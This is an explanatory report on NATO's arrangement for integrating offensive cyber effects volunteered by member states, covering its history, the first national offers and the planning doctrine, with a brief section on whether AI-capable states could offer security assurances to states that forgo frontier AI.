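# NATO's arrangement for volunteered national cyber effects, and whether AI-capable states could defend others on similar terms

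## NATO, cyber effects and the question of protecting states that forgo frontier AI

In 2018, members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) agreed on an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA), through which they contribute the results of their own offensive cyber operations to the alliance's missions. For example, a NATO commander about to send aircraft across a defended border might ask for an enemy radar network to stop working for two hours, and one member's cyber unit would shut it down without telling the commander how.

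NATO has no offensive cyber forces of its own. It stated in its factsheet *NATO Cyber Defence* (2019) that it had no plans to develop any and that members keep control of theirs at all times. NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre, at Mons in Belgium, is the military staff that coordinates cyber operations. Its then head, Major General Wolfgang Renner, told a conference that NATO would not carry out offensive operations but would integrate effects from members willing to volunteer them (Breaking Defense, 2018). The volunteering state, or offering ally, commands its own people throughout and can refuse, limit or stop the operation. NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) argued in *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026) that this separation is a sensible adaptation to the way states hold their cyber forces.

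### How NATO decides

NATO has thirty-two member states, and all of them sit on the North Atlantic Council, its highest political body. As NATO explains in *Consensus decision-making at NATO* (2023), members consult, without voting, until they reach a decision they can all accept. The same rule applies in every committee below the Council.

NATO decides by consensus, but a government can let a decision through without explicitly approving it. Leo Michel, in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024), describes the "silence procedure" that NATO uses when governments cannot state their positions at the table. An official circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes unless a member objects in writing before then. This flexibility mattered in 1999, when NATO went to war over Kosovo and polls showed 95 percent of the Greek public against the intervention. The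 Greek government did not block the decision, but it did not join the combat missions either, because agreeing that NATO should act does not commit a member to take part.

The rule can also cause deadlock. In early 2003, as war in Iraq approached, France, Germany and Belgium objected to NATO planning for Türkiye's defence. The stand-off lasted several days, until Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to a committee on which France had no seat.

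The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), General Alexus Grynkewich as of September 2026 (NATO, 2026), commands NATO operations. SACEUR can ask governments for forces but cannot take them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) generally allows offensive cyber operations only within an operation or mission that the Council has approved, and any exception needs the Council's express consent. An offensive cyber contribution therefore requires all the members to accept the operation and the offering ally to agree separately to do the hacking.

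### What Article 5 does and does not require

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. That wording was a compromise. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the European founders wanted American forces to come automatically, but the United States declined to promise this. Michel traces the refusal to concern in Congress about ceding its constitutional power to declare war to an international organisation.

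The duty arises when a member has suffered an armed attack and asks for, or consents to, collective help. It is limited geographically, chiefly to the North Atlantic area north of the Tropic of Cancer. Under the treaty, a member's constitution may also restrict what it can do, for instance by requiring a parliamentary vote before troops go abroad. Members' leaders have agreed that a significant cyber attack may count as an armed attack, and they would judge each case separately. A rough test in NATO's 2020 doctrine is whether the same harm would amount to an armed attack if physical means had caused it. A temporary denial of service would normally fall short, though it might qualify if it cleared the way for a conventional assault.

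NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council agreed within 24 hours that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad. On 2 October, after hearing the results of the investigations, it confirmed that the article applied. Two days later it agreed on eight measures, none of which committed a member to combat. They included sharing intelligence, opening airspace, ports and airfields to US forces, and standing ready to send ships and radar aircraft. Seven radar aircraft then patrolled American skies until May 2002.

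Under Article 5, a NATO member may not ignore an attack on another, but it has wide freedom to decide what help to send. Much of the article's deterrent effect comes from the troops that members station on one another's territory and the exercises they hold there, which an adversary can see.

### Defence, espionage and attack

Defensive cyber operations protect networks that NATO owns or has permission to enter. NATO does this work itself, and in 2019 it had a team of 200 watching its networks around the clock. The 2020 doctrine defines an offensive operation as one that projects power in or through cyberspace to create effects that achieve military objectives. In practice, whether NATO may act itself or must ask a member to act depends more on access rights than on motive. If NATO wants to create an effect on a system it has no authority to enter, such as disabling a foreign server that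 someone is using to attack its networks, the request has to go through SCEPVA even though the purpose is defensive.

Espionage does not fit clearly into either category. Jensen (2022), in *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations*, finds NATO's definition of an offensive operation very broad and returns to an older American distinction between "exploitation" and "attack". Exploitation means entering a system to gather information without altering the system. Attack means disrupting, degrading or destroying data, computers or the machinery they control. The 2015 operation against Ukraine's electricity grid, which Jensen attributes to Russia, was an attack in this sense because it struck equipment in substations and cut power to nearly 225,000 people.

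In practice, a government that finds an intruder in its networks may be unable to tell espionage from attack, because spying on a system is often the first step towards attacking it. The difficult questions about SCEPVA concern attack, and Jensen sets espionage aside on the ground that intelligence collection has always been a national matter within NATO.

### Capability and effect

A cyber capability is the people, software, access and intelligence that make an operation possible, and a cyber effect is what happens to the target. NATO's doctrine defines several effects. *Degrading* a system means cutting its performance, normally to a stated level. *Disrupting* it means denying its use completely for a period, with a start and stop time, as in a two-hour radar failure. *Destroying* it means denying its use completely and irreparably. *Manipulating* means controlling or altering the adversary's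 information or systems in a way that helps the commander.

None of these definitions covers how the operator gets into the target system. A commander can specify an effect and receive it without knowing anything about the capability behind it, and SCEPVA depends on this separation. The separation would make less sense for a borrowed bomber, because other members already know roughly how bombers work, whereas cyber methods lose their value much more easily once disclosed.

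A conventional attacker willing to bear the losses can often overcome a strong defence with more aircraft or heavier weapons. Jensen points out that an advanced cyber operation cannot succeed through added force, because it can get past a defence only through a flaw the defender does not know about. The flaw may be a programming error that the software's maker has not discovered (a zero-day vulnerability), a connected device with weak security settings, equipment that somebody has tampered with, or an employee who reliably opens malicious emails.

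Besides finding a flaw, an attacker has to learn the target's particular combination of software, hardware and operating routines beforehand, usually in secret, and secure a way in. Simple operations can be quick, but NATO warns in its doctrine that this preparation can take significantly longer than it would with traditional weapons when the target is complex or the commander wants a precise effect with little collateral damage.

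A defender can undo all of that preparation overnight by installing an update, changing a password or retraining the careless employee, perhaps without knowing that anyone was planning an attack. An extra layer of concrete on a bunker is visible in a photograph, but a software update may give no outward sign, so the attacker may learn of it only when the operation has no effect. A successful attack also tends to end the opportunity. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance* notes that the adversary eventually fixes the flaw that the attacker used.

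Jensen limits the argument to advanced capabilities built for a specific target. Cruder tools, some of them similar to those criminals use, depend less on a single secret, and allies could in principle share them. A leak can damage an advanced capability as much as a repair to the targeted system can, so members have a strong motive to keep such capabilities secret even from each other.

### How members lend their other forces

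NATO owns a few specialised assets, such as radar aircraft, but depends on its members for nearly everything else. NATO's *Troop contributions* describes how members provide forces once the Council has approved an operation. Military planners work out the minimum forces required, and SACEUR's headquarters sends the list to the members. They make formal offers at a conference, and each then confirms in writing what it will send and under what restrictions. National governments make the final decision, so contributions of conventional forces are voluntary, as are contributions of cyber effects.

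The difference is that the battalion then works within NATO's command structure. The White House's *U.S. Contributions to NATO Capabilities* (2016) noted that the United States, like every ally, transfers forces to NATO only when SACEUR requests them for a particular operation. NATO commanders direct the unit for that operation, but its soldiers remain members of their own armed forces and, under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, should continue to follow their own national laws.

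Members also declare units before a crisis, so that planners know what is available. NATO checks whether those units meet its requirements, and in 2022 the members agreed a new NATO Force Model intended to make more forces available at high readiness. A NATO official told the UK Defence Journal, in *Europe to backfill as US trims NATO force pledges*, that some members declare everything they have, while France, the United Kingdom and Canada appeared to hold units back for national tasks. The official predicted that governments would give SACEUR those units too if Russia invaded.

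This kind of planning affects which military capabilities states choose to own. Jensen gives the example of Denmark, which in 2004 gave up its submarines and land-based air defence to concentrate on forces it could send abroad. A country can sensibly do that only if it trusts others to provide the capabilities it gives up.

Even after a transfer, a government may attach caveats, which are limits on how or where NATO may use its forces. For example, if an unidentified object enters allied airspace, one state may let its pilots fire based on a radar reading, while another requires them to see the object first (Euronews, 2025). Such differences make it harder for SACEUR to act quickly, although NATO officials denied that caveats had caused trouble when nearly 20 drones crossed into allied airspace in September 2025. In Afghanistan, some military leaders felt that their troops faced more than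 their fair share of the danger because other governments had restricted theirs. Michel adds that public and private pressure from NATO commanders reduced the number of caveats.

SACEUR can at least read a caveat in advance and plan around it. Under SCEPVA, Jensen finds, NATO planners in principle have no prior knowledge of what members could provide and no command over the units that provide it. By that measure, NATO coordinates offensive cyber capabilities less closely than nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed members also keep the decision to use their weapons, but the weapons' general characteristics are well known, and most NATO members have discussed them in a Nuclear Planning Group since 1966. NATO's 2019 factsheet compared members' ownership of their cyber capabilities to their ownership of tanks, ships and aircraft. The comparison is accurate about ownership, but NATO can count the tanks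 and can direct them once a government has lent them.

### States that forgo frontier AI

A similar problem of trust could arise over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI-capable state has such models or can direct their use through companies under its jurisdiction; a restraining state agrees to limit or forgo their development. The restraining state would have reason to fear that an AI-capable rival might find flaws in its networks faster than its own engineers could repair them, or pull ahead in weapons and intelligence, and it might struggle even to judge how far behind it was. A promise by AI-capable states not to attack it would remove part of the danger, but would not protect it from a state that broke the promise or never made it. A positive security assurance is a promise to come to a state's aid if another attacks or threatens it. Article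 5 is the nearest equivalent within NATO, but NATO's members all promise to protect one another, whereas a restraining state might offer mainly its restraint in return. The AI-capable state would probably want to keep control of its models, its operators and the final decision, much as an offering ally does, and the restraining state would have to judge whether help on those terms was dependable enough to justify going without frontier AI of its own.

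## 2014 to 2019: the decision to accept national cyber effects and the first offers

NATO moved towards using cyber attacks volunteered by its members in stages, between its 2014 Wales summit and its 2018 Brussels summit. The early stages concerned law and defence. Defence ministers agreed to draw on members' offensive capabilities only in late 2017, a few months after the United Kingdom publicly offered its own.

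### Wales, 2014: international law and Article 5

At the Wales summit in September 2014, NATO's leaders endorsed an Enhanced Cyber Defence Policy from that May. According to NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration*, the policy recognises that international law applies in cyberspace, including the UN Charter and international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armed forces may fight. The leaders also made cyber defence part of collective defence, because a cyber attack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional one. They agreed to decide case by case whether a cyber attack would lead them to invoke Article 5.

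The policy also made defending NATO's own networks the alliance's basic responsibility, and made members responsible for developing the means to protect theirs. Members would help one another in a "spirit of solidarity", a phrase that did not commit them to any particular form of help.

The later arrangement depends on the declaration's paragraphs on cyber defence, although they contain nothing about offensive operations. Once leaders had accepted that humanitarian law applies in cyberspace, a commander who wanted a cyber effect on a power station had to consider civilian harm, as before an air strike. Leaders also made cyber defence part of collective defence, so a government could present an offensive contribution as help for an ally.

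NATO leaders deliberately set no threshold for invoking Article 5. Sorin Ducaru, then the senior NATO official for cyber defence, defended this choice in Breaking Defense's *NATO Hews to Strategic Ambiguity on Cyber Deterrence* (2014). He argued that the treaty's drafters had meant governments to invoke the article politically, in a specific context, and had never contemplated an attack like that of September 2001. In *Offense as the New Defense*, a brief for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, Arts (2018) says this kind of vagueness prevents attackers from aiming just below the threshold, but also gives hostile states a grey area to exploit.

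NATO members agreed more easily that international law applies in cyberspace than on how it applies. When NATO issued its cyberspace doctrine in January 2020, the United Kingdom attached a formal reservation on sovereignty. Under the doctrine, a cyber operation can breach another state's sovereignty, depending on the context. The British government does not accept that current law contains a specific rule of this kind for cyberspace, beyond the existing ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The United Kingdom could therefore consider it lawful to briefly enter a server in a neutral country when another ally would not.

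Members have been slow to publish their views on such questions. By early 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, 17 allies had issued national positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. Ten more relied solely on the European Union's common position, and Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Türkiye had published nothing.

### Warsaw, 2016: cyberspace becomes a domain of operations

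In July 2016, at a summit in Warsaw, NATO leaders recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations alongside land, sea and air. This meant that NATO's military staff would include cyberspace in operational planning, training and exercises. NATO later described the decision as defensive, saying it would help commanders better protect their missions against cyber threats.

Members already lent NATO most of its land, sea and air forces, so the decision to treat cyberspace as a domain suggested that they might lend cyber forces too, including for attack. An article that SD Québec reposted says that this recognition "opens the way" for voluntary national contributions to NATO's operations. In a speech that Defence Online reported, Sir Michael Fallon, the British Defence Secretary, called the decision a breakthrough that Britain had helped to achieve.

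At the same summit leaders adopted a Cyber Defence Pledge, which reaffirmed that each member is responsible for the cyber defences of its own infrastructure and networks. NATO based this on Article 3 of the treaty, under which members maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack. Together, the two decisions gave NATO's commanders a new area to plan for but left the means of acting in it with national governments.

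### The 2017 principles and the 2018 framework

The first NATO document known to accept offensive contributions is PO(2017)0501, dated 30 October 2017. Its title records the approval of "Principles to Support the Integration of Sovereign Cyber Effects" that allies provide voluntarily. On 8 November, defence ministers met in Brussels, and Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg announced the agreement at a press conference (NATO, 2017). He said NATO would be able to integrate members' national cyber capabilities into its missions while nations kept full ownership of them. The ministers also agreed on the outline of a new command structure, which included the Cyberspace Operations Centre.

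One reporter asked Stoltenberg whether a cyber weapon was less harmful than a bomb. He replied that a cyber effect might be the more proportionate response, since NATO aimed to use the minimum force necessary, and cited some allies' cyber operations against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. When another reporter asked whether NATO might use such effects to support its troops in Poland and the Baltic states, he declined to speculate.

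A third reporter asked whether any ally had offered offensive capabilities that day, and whether NATO would start asking members for specific ones through its defence planning process, as it does for other forces. Stoltenberg named no offers. He said ministers had agreed the principles, and each nation would decide what it was willing to contribute to a given mission. He added that it was too early to say how the contributions would fit into NATO's planning.

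A second document, MCM-0112-2018, followed on 31 May 2018. Its title describes a "Framework Mechanism" for integrating the volunteered effects, so it presumably sets out how a commander requests one and how a member responds. Six weeks later, in the *Brussels Summit Declaration*, NATO leaders announced that they had agreed how to integrate "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies" into operations and missions, under "strong political oversight". They also confirmed that NATO would set up the Cyberspace Operations Centre, which it expected to be fully operational in 2023.

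The formal texts refer to "effects", whereas Stoltenberg generally spoke of integrating "capabilities". The looser word could give the impression that NATO was acquiring a pool of hackers and software under its own command. The Kosciuszko Institute, a Polish think tank, expected something close to this before the leaders met in 2018. Its *2018 NATO Summit in cyber context* listed the new centre among the bodies that would have "operational control" over contributed cyber means. But Stoltenberg had already said in November 2017 that the capabilities would remain under full national control.

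The summit declarations and the 2020 doctrine are public. NATO does not appear to have released the principles or the framework, and their numbers, dates and titles are known mainly because the doctrine lists them among related documents. Members have also disclosed little. The Royal Danish Defence College's *Joint Doctrine for Military Cyberspace Operations* (2019) names SCEPVA in a footnote and refers the reader to a classified annex. The public record therefore shows that all the members accepted the arrangement, but not what conditions any of them insisted on first.

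### Why NATO did not build its own offensive force

NATO usually explains the decision by saying that cyberspace should work like the other domains. C4ISRNET's *NATO's tougher approach to cyberthreats is all about operationalization* (2018) reports that NATO will rely on voluntary contributions by allies, as it does elsewhere. This does not fully explain the decision, because NATO does own a few assets, such as radar aircraft, and could in principle have added a small cyber unit to them.

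Politics made a common NATO unit unattractive. Emmott (2017), in *NATO mulls 'offensive defense' with cyber warfare rules*, reported for Reuters that the use of malware was a sensitive subject in Europe, where democratic governments did not want to appear to copy authoritarian tactics. A common unit would have made every member a part-owner of offensive tools, but under a voluntary arrangement a government with doubts could approve the policy without owning or operating any.

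Several members also already had the expertise, having built offensive capabilities before 2017, sometimes inside their intelligence services. A NATO unit would have needed much of the same intelligence to break into a target, and Arts reports that lack of trust was already holding back intelligence sharing within NATO. Some governments feared that an intruder could steal their secrets from an ally with weaker defences. The United States, which supplied a large share of the intelligence, resisted greater openness most strongly.

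The choice left Stoltenberg with an awkward position to defend. In October 2018 a BBC correspondent put it to him that NATO surely needed its own offensive capability to deter cyber attacks. Stoltenberg answered that NATO would respond proportionately, sometimes through individual allies and sometimes together. When a second reporter asked whether he regarded NATO as having offensive cyber capabilities, he replied, according to NATO's transcript, that NATO had integrated national capabilities and that "we call them national cyber capabilities". He was describing attack tools that NATO might benefit from but did not possess, and the term let him avoid answering yes or no.

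### Seven allies look for common principles

Before a member could contribute a cyber attack to a joint operation, its armed forces needed some idea of when an attack was justified. Emmott reported in November 2017 that the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Norway, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands were drafting principles on this and hoped to agree on them by early 2019. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, a research centre affiliated to NATO, was coordinating the drafting.

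US Navy Commander Michael Widmann, who worked at the centre, said the aim was to change commanders' mindset so that they would see computers as having an offensive use, like aircraft and ships. A commander with both an aircraft and a cyber tool available for a mission would consider which was better suited to producing the desired effect. Some allies believed, for example, that shutting down an enemy power plant by cyber attack could be more effective than bombing it.

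The seven governments were working separately from the full alliance, which had only just approved its own principles for how a member could contribute an effect. The seven's principles dealt with what would justify using one. As a small group, they could make progress on this without waiting for every member, and they included most of the states with something to contribute. Of the first five allies to make offers, only Estonia was not among the seven.

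NATO's cyberspace doctrine, published in January 2020, about a year after the group's target date, may incorporate some of the group's work. Members did not fully agree on it. Besides the British reservation on sovereignty, the United States warned that where the text conflicted with NATO's more senior doctrines, American personnel would follow their own national doctrine. Denmark had taken a similar position in 2019. When Danish forces conduct cyber operations for the alliance, they apply both Danish and NATO doctrine, but Danish doctrine prevails where the two differ. The Royal Danish Defence College cites SCEPVA specifically as a case in which a member applies its national doctrine.

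This is a practical form of national control. A commander in Mons and a cyber unit in Copenhagen may agree on the effect they want but follow different rules for achieving it.

### The first five offers

**United Kingdom.** Fallon made the British offer on 27 June 2017, in a speech at a Chatham House conference on cyber security; the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2017) confirms the occasion. He described British cyber operations against the Islamic State group as a success and offered similar support to future NATO operations. Hackers had attacked Parliament's email accounts the previous Friday, and most newspapers, like BBC News' *UK defence secretary threatens military strikes against hackers*, led with his warning that Britain might answer a cyber attack by air, land or sea as well as online. The Independent's *Petya cyber attack* also reported the offer to NATO.

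He repeated the offer that autumn in an article for the New Statesman, where he described Britain as one of the first members to "publicly offer offensive cyber support to Alliance operations as and when required". The capability came from the National Offensive Cyber Programme, which he said allowed Britain to integrate cyber into all its military operations. He did not say in the article who would decide that support was required, or which minister would have to approve it.

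Fallon announced the British offer in June 2017, four months before NATO approved the principles for accepting such help. The alliance had no agreed way to take it up, so the offer's immediate value was political. It gave other governments a public example to follow while they negotiated the rules.

**Denmark.** On 3 October 2018, Stoltenberg named the United Kingdom and Denmark as allies that had already announced contributions, according to a NATO transcript. The fullest account of what Denmark intended is on a Danish Ministry of Defence web page last updated in November 2022. It says that with cyber weapons, Denmark "can deliver an effective strike against a target in NATO's operational areas". Danish operators could do this from facilities in Denmark.

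The unit responsible, the Computer Network Operations (CNO) Capacity, is part of the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, according to *Dansk offensiv cybermagt* (2020) from the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies. The Chief of Defence directs its offensive work during a military operation, and at other times it is available to the head of the intelligence service. Unlike a request for most battalions, a NATO request for cyber effects would therefore compete with intelligence work for the same people.

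Denmark also has the clearest public rule on approval, which requires parliament to consent before the country contributes offensive cyber effects to NATO. In December 2014, more than a year before NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain, members of the parties behind the defence agreement then in force asked how far parliament would be involved when the armed forces used their planned cyber attack capacity. The Ministry of Defence set up a working group with the foreign and justice ministries and the intelligence service to clarify this.

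Denmark appears to have announced its offer before the unit was ready. Stoltenberg counted Denmark among the contributors in October 2018. The ministry says Denmark has been able to contribute offensively since 2019, and the Centre for Military Studies reports that the armed forces declared the unit fully active around the turn of 2020.

**United States.** The American offer came the day after Stoltenberg's remarks. Katie Wheelbarger, a senior Pentagon official, had already told reporters that Washington would formally announce it was "prepared to offer NATO its cyber capabilities if asked", according to Stars and Stripes' *US is ready to lend more cybertools to NATO* (2018).

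Defense Secretary James Mattis made the announcement on 4 October 2018, at a meeting of defence ministers in Brussels. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *US to make cyber capabilities available to NATO* quotes him saying the United States "will provide national cyber contributions to help Nato fight in this important domain". His wording is firmer than Wheelbarger's because it omits "if asked", but it is less precise about what the contributions are. Arts reports that the Pentagon indicated the United States would keep control of its personnel and capabilities.

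Offensive operations need White House authority as well as the Pentagon's willingness to carry them out. The administration had just become more willing to grant that authority, and in September 2018 it authorised offensive cyber operations to deter foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's new cyber strategy that month introduced "defending forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, even when that activity falls short of armed conflict.

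Arts saw the timing as a reason for caution. If the United States acted more aggressively on its own while also contributing to NATO operations, an adversary might not be able to tell the two apart. An American operation that other allies had never discussed could then draw them into a conflict. Arts wanted NATO to define in advance how it would respond to various kinds of attack, above and below the level of Article 5. The concern is serious, although NATO's rule that effects must normally serve an operation the Council has approved separates the two kinds of activity, at least on paper.

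Mattis named the Netherlands, along with the United Kingdom, Denmark and Estonia, as countries whose example the United States was following, but he did not describe what any of them had offered. The Dutch armed forces already had a cyber command by 2017, according to Emmott, and the Netherlands was one of the seven states drafting common principles.

On the day of Mattis's announcement, the Dutch government revealed that it had caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Dutch services had disrupted the operation that April with British help, and the government had expelled four officers. The disclosure gave ministers a fresh example of the threat, and Stoltenberg thanked "several more Allies" the same day for offering their capabilities. The disclosure received much more public attention than the terms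 of the Dutch offer of offensive cyber capabilities to NATO.

**Estonia.** In 2007 Estonia suffered one of the first large-scale cyber attacks on a country. It was still building its offensive capability when Mattis put it on his list. In November 2017 the government planned to open a cyber command in 2018 and have it fully operational, with offensive weapons, by 2020. Erki Kodar, who oversaw cyber policy at the defence ministry, told Emmott, "You cannot only defend in cyberspace." If the command kept to that schedule, Estonia, like Denmark, was counted as a contributor well before it reached full strength.

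These two cases suggest that a public offer was sometimes a statement of intent rather than a capability a commander could have requested at the time. That does not make the offers empty, since both countries may have had a partial capability earlier, and governments often commit to a policy before the equipment is ready. But the allies listed as offering effects in 2018 did not necessarily all have units on standby.

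### Who has to approve an operation

Some governments said more than others about the national approval an operation would need. Denmark requires a parliamentary decision. Germany made its offer at a meeting of defence ministers in February 2019. According to SecurityWeek, Defence Minister Ursula von der Leyen said that Germany could now provide cyber capabilities, as it already provided land, air and naval forces, "within the national and legal framework that we have", but Germany did not explain the legal limits. German officials confirmed that the offer included offensive elements. When Fallon and Mattis announced their countries' offers, they did not say who would have to approve an operation for NATO.

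An offer's usefulness to a commander who needs an effect at a particular moment depends partly on who must approve the operation. If a defence minister can authorise it alone, a government may be able to answer a request within hours. A parliamentary vote is likely to take longer and may be hard to hold without revealing that an operation is coming, although parliaments can meet in closed session or consent in advance to a whole mission.

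A Chatham House paper treats the level at which a state approves offensive cyber operations as evidence of how risky it considers them. The paper argues that a state which reserves the decision for its most senior leaders probably regards such operations as risky, while one that delegates it probably does not. Its author interviewed cyber experts from nine NATO states and asked, among other things, how and at what level their governments authorise these operations. The author considers this indicator neglected, since most writing on the subject concentrates on the United States or on the most destructive attacks imaginable, which are rare.

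Some interviewees said the questions had stretched them to their limit. Others had passed the questions around their departments to start a better-informed discussion. This suggests that several governments with offensive capabilities, or an interest in them, had not fully worked out what they thought about the usefulness and risks of cyber attack. An ally might therefore sincerely offer an effect without knowing how it would decide on a request to use it.

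### How many allies have made offers

The number of allies offering cyber effects rose quickly after the Brussels summit, partly because Stoltenberg encouraged them. In a speech before the summit, excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *Stoltenberg Provides Details of NATO's Cyber Policy*, he welcomed some allies' contributions and hoped that more would come forward in July. Five countries had done so by 4 October 2018, and Germany became the sixth publicly named contributor in February 2019.

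On 23 May 2019, at a NATO conference in London, British Foreign Secretary Jeremy Hunt said that Britain had been the first ally to offer its offensive cyber capabilities and that eight others had since done the same. The UK government's *NATO Cyber Defence Pledge conference* transcript does not name the eight. Including Britain, nine allies had now made offers, three of which were not yet on the public lists prompted by Mattis and the German announcement. These nine may not be the same as the nine states in the Chatham House interviews.

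NATO had 29 members at the time, so a little under a third had made an offer. The figure is more than seven years old, and three countries have joined the alliance since. It is best treated as a minimum for 2019 rather than an estimate for 2026.

The number would be hard to interpret even if it were up to date. It counts the United States, which had by far the most sophisticated capabilities in NATO, the same as a country whose cyber command was a year old. It also doesn't show whether an ally would agree to a particular request.

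### What the public offers leave unspecified

NATO's leaders launched a Readiness Initiative for conventional forces on the same day in July 2018 that they approved the cyber arrangement. Members would offer an additional 30 major warships, 30 heavy or medium battalions and 30 squadrons of combat aircraft, with supporting forces, all available within 30 days. Outsiders can check such a commitment, at least roughly, by counting the units and asking how quickly they could move.

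None of the cyber offers has equivalent terms. Fallon, Wheelbarger, Mattis and von der Leyen did not say how many operations or operators their countries would provide, whether they would disrupt a system for an hour or destroy it, or which kinds of target they would refuse. Fallon came closest to stating readiness with "as and when required", but he gave no deadline. They also did not say how long the offers would last. A new government could presumably let an offer lapse without announcing it, because nobody outside would see a unit leave.

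Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because a cyber unit cannot promise to disable a certain number of radar networks within 30 days, given the preparation each one requires. The vagueness is also partly deliberate. Hunt argued in London that NATO should be clear about its determination to act but keep "constructive ambiguity about exactly what we would do in specific circumstances". An adversary who knew that Britain had offered only short disruptions of military networks could stop worrying about other cyber effects. In October 2018, Stoltenberg refused to discuss when or how NATO would use the capabilities, saying that speculation would only create uncertainty.

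But the ambiguity affects allies as well as adversaries. A defence planner in Vilnius or Oslo can use an offer of 30 battalions to help work out how many their own country needs. A promise of "national cyber contributions" gives the planner no basis for deciding which offensive capabilities to do without. NATO's 2019 factsheet described setting targets for members' cyber defences but mentioned none for the effects they might volunteer. A small ally could take some reassurance from the American and British offers, but it could not plan on receiving a particular effect from either country by a particular date.

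## The 2020 doctrine: how a request to an ally becomes a cyber effect

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (AJP-3.20) is the fullest public account of how the alliance obtains a cyber effect from a member. All the allies had to approve the text, which took effect in January 2020. AJP-3.20 describes how a headquarters plans a cyber operation and chooses targets, but it refers readers to the unpublished 2018 framework for the details of volunteered effects, so outsiders have to infer some of the steps between a commander's request and an ally's operation.

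The 2020 edition of AJP-3.20 still appears to be current, although a commercial catalogue lists it as superseded without naming a successor. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu describes a review of AJP-3.20 as under way. They wrote the paper for the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), the research centre in Tallinn. Cyber planners follow the sequence of stages in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026), which appeared in a new edition in June 2026, so some of the stages in AJP-3.20 may now have different names or a different order.

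### An approved operation and a radar network

An invented case illustrates the procedure. A hostile state has attacked a NATO member and cut off one of its garrisons. The North Atlantic Council has approved an operation to relieve the garrison, and NATO transport aircraft have to fly through airspace that the enemy watches with four radars. The radars send their data to one control centre, which passes the positions of approaching aircraft to missile batteries. The NATO commander wants this network to stop working from 02:00 to 04:00 on a particular night.

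When the Council approves an operation, it approves a plan with rules of engagement, which limit when and how the military may use force. In this case the rules would have to permit cyber effects on air defences. The operation also needs a basis in international law. NATO recognises three: self-defence, a mandate from the UN Security Council, or an invitation from the state where the operation takes place. Here the basis is collective self-defence.

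The commander could also blind the network by having aircraft bomb the control centre or jam the radars with radio signals. A cyber operation acts on the network's software or data instead, and operators can sometimes make the effect reversible. A reversible effect would suit a commander who expects civilian controllers to need the radars after the fighting.

### From the commander's aim to a target list

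NATO expects the commander to consider volunteered effects when writing the first planning guidance, before the staff have settled on a plan. Planners may have to keep sensitive cyber operations in a separate compartment, so some of the staff may not know about this part of the work.

The staff then work with intelligence officers, targeting specialists and the Cyberspace Operations Centre to list the effects they want and the ones they want to avoid. In the radar case, they want the missile batteries to receive no aircraft positions for two hours, without cutting off civilian air-traffic controllers who use the same data or spreading a fault into a neighbouring country's network. They also have to consider retaliation, since an adversary with its own hackers can respond by attacking NATO members at home.

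Next, the staff draw up alternative courses of action, perhaps one using a cyber effect and another using jamming. For each, they choose measures of effectiveness, the signs that would show whether the effect had worked. The Centre validates the proposed cyber effects, and the commander chooses a course of action. Validation presumably means checking that an effect is technically plausible and that the staff have described it precisely enough for an ally to act on. The Centre could hardly certify an ally's tool at this stage, since NATO planners in principle do not know what members could provide.

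The radar control centre goes through the same targeting process as a bombing target. Staff nominate it, working groups develop the case for it, and a board decides whether to put it on the joint prioritised target list. Reviewers check that it is a lawful military target and that attacking it fits the plan and the rules of engagement. Sharing one list also helps prevent accidents, such as an air unit bombing the control centre an hour before a cyber unit is due to switch it off.

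The Cyberspace Operations Centre began work on 31 August 2018. It reports directly to SACEUR and in theory ranks alongside NATO's land, air and maritime commands, according to Breaking Defense. Its tasks are to make the best use of cyber effects across NATO's operations, supply expertise to SACEUR and other headquarters, advise on planning, and help fit volunteered effects into operations. Its advice draws on NATO's "recognised cyberspace picture", a regularly updated view of the relevant networks and adversaries' positions in them. NATO put this work in one place because operators at a single site can create effects in several distant theatres.

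Staff have found it hard to use the doctrine's terms consistently, at least in training. *Planning Cyberspace Operations* (Arik, Venables and Ottis, 2022) studied a cyber headquarters of 23 people during Crossed Swords, an exercise that the CCDCOE ran in December 2021. Nineteen of them answered a questionnaire, and each described a cyber operation differently. The study reports that 73 percent of the staff did not share a uniform understanding of cyber terms, and that fewer than half understood their operating environment. Participants suggested adding a targeting officer, and legal advisers wanted a larger part in the planning.

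This confusion occurred at one small training headquarters five years ago, but similar confusion could be dangerous in the radar case. If the commander asked for disruption and the ally understood degradation, the aircraft might fly towards a network that was still partly working.

### Inside the offering ally

NATO has not published how a request reaches an ally. Presumably the Centre gives one or more willing allies the target, the desired effect and the timing, and an ally that thinks it can help replies with an offer and any conditions. C2COE describes the contributions as voluntary and case by case, so an ally that had publicly promised to support NATO could still turn down a particular request.

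Danish doctrine suggests what a useful request contains. The Royal Danish Defence College advises commanders to explain the purpose of the effect they want and leave the method to the cyber unit. For example, if a commander asks for the missile batteries to receive no aircraft positions between 02:00 and 04:00, the ally can interfere with either the control centre's software or its data links to the batteries. A request to make a particular server fail would remove that choice, and the ally may have no way into that server.
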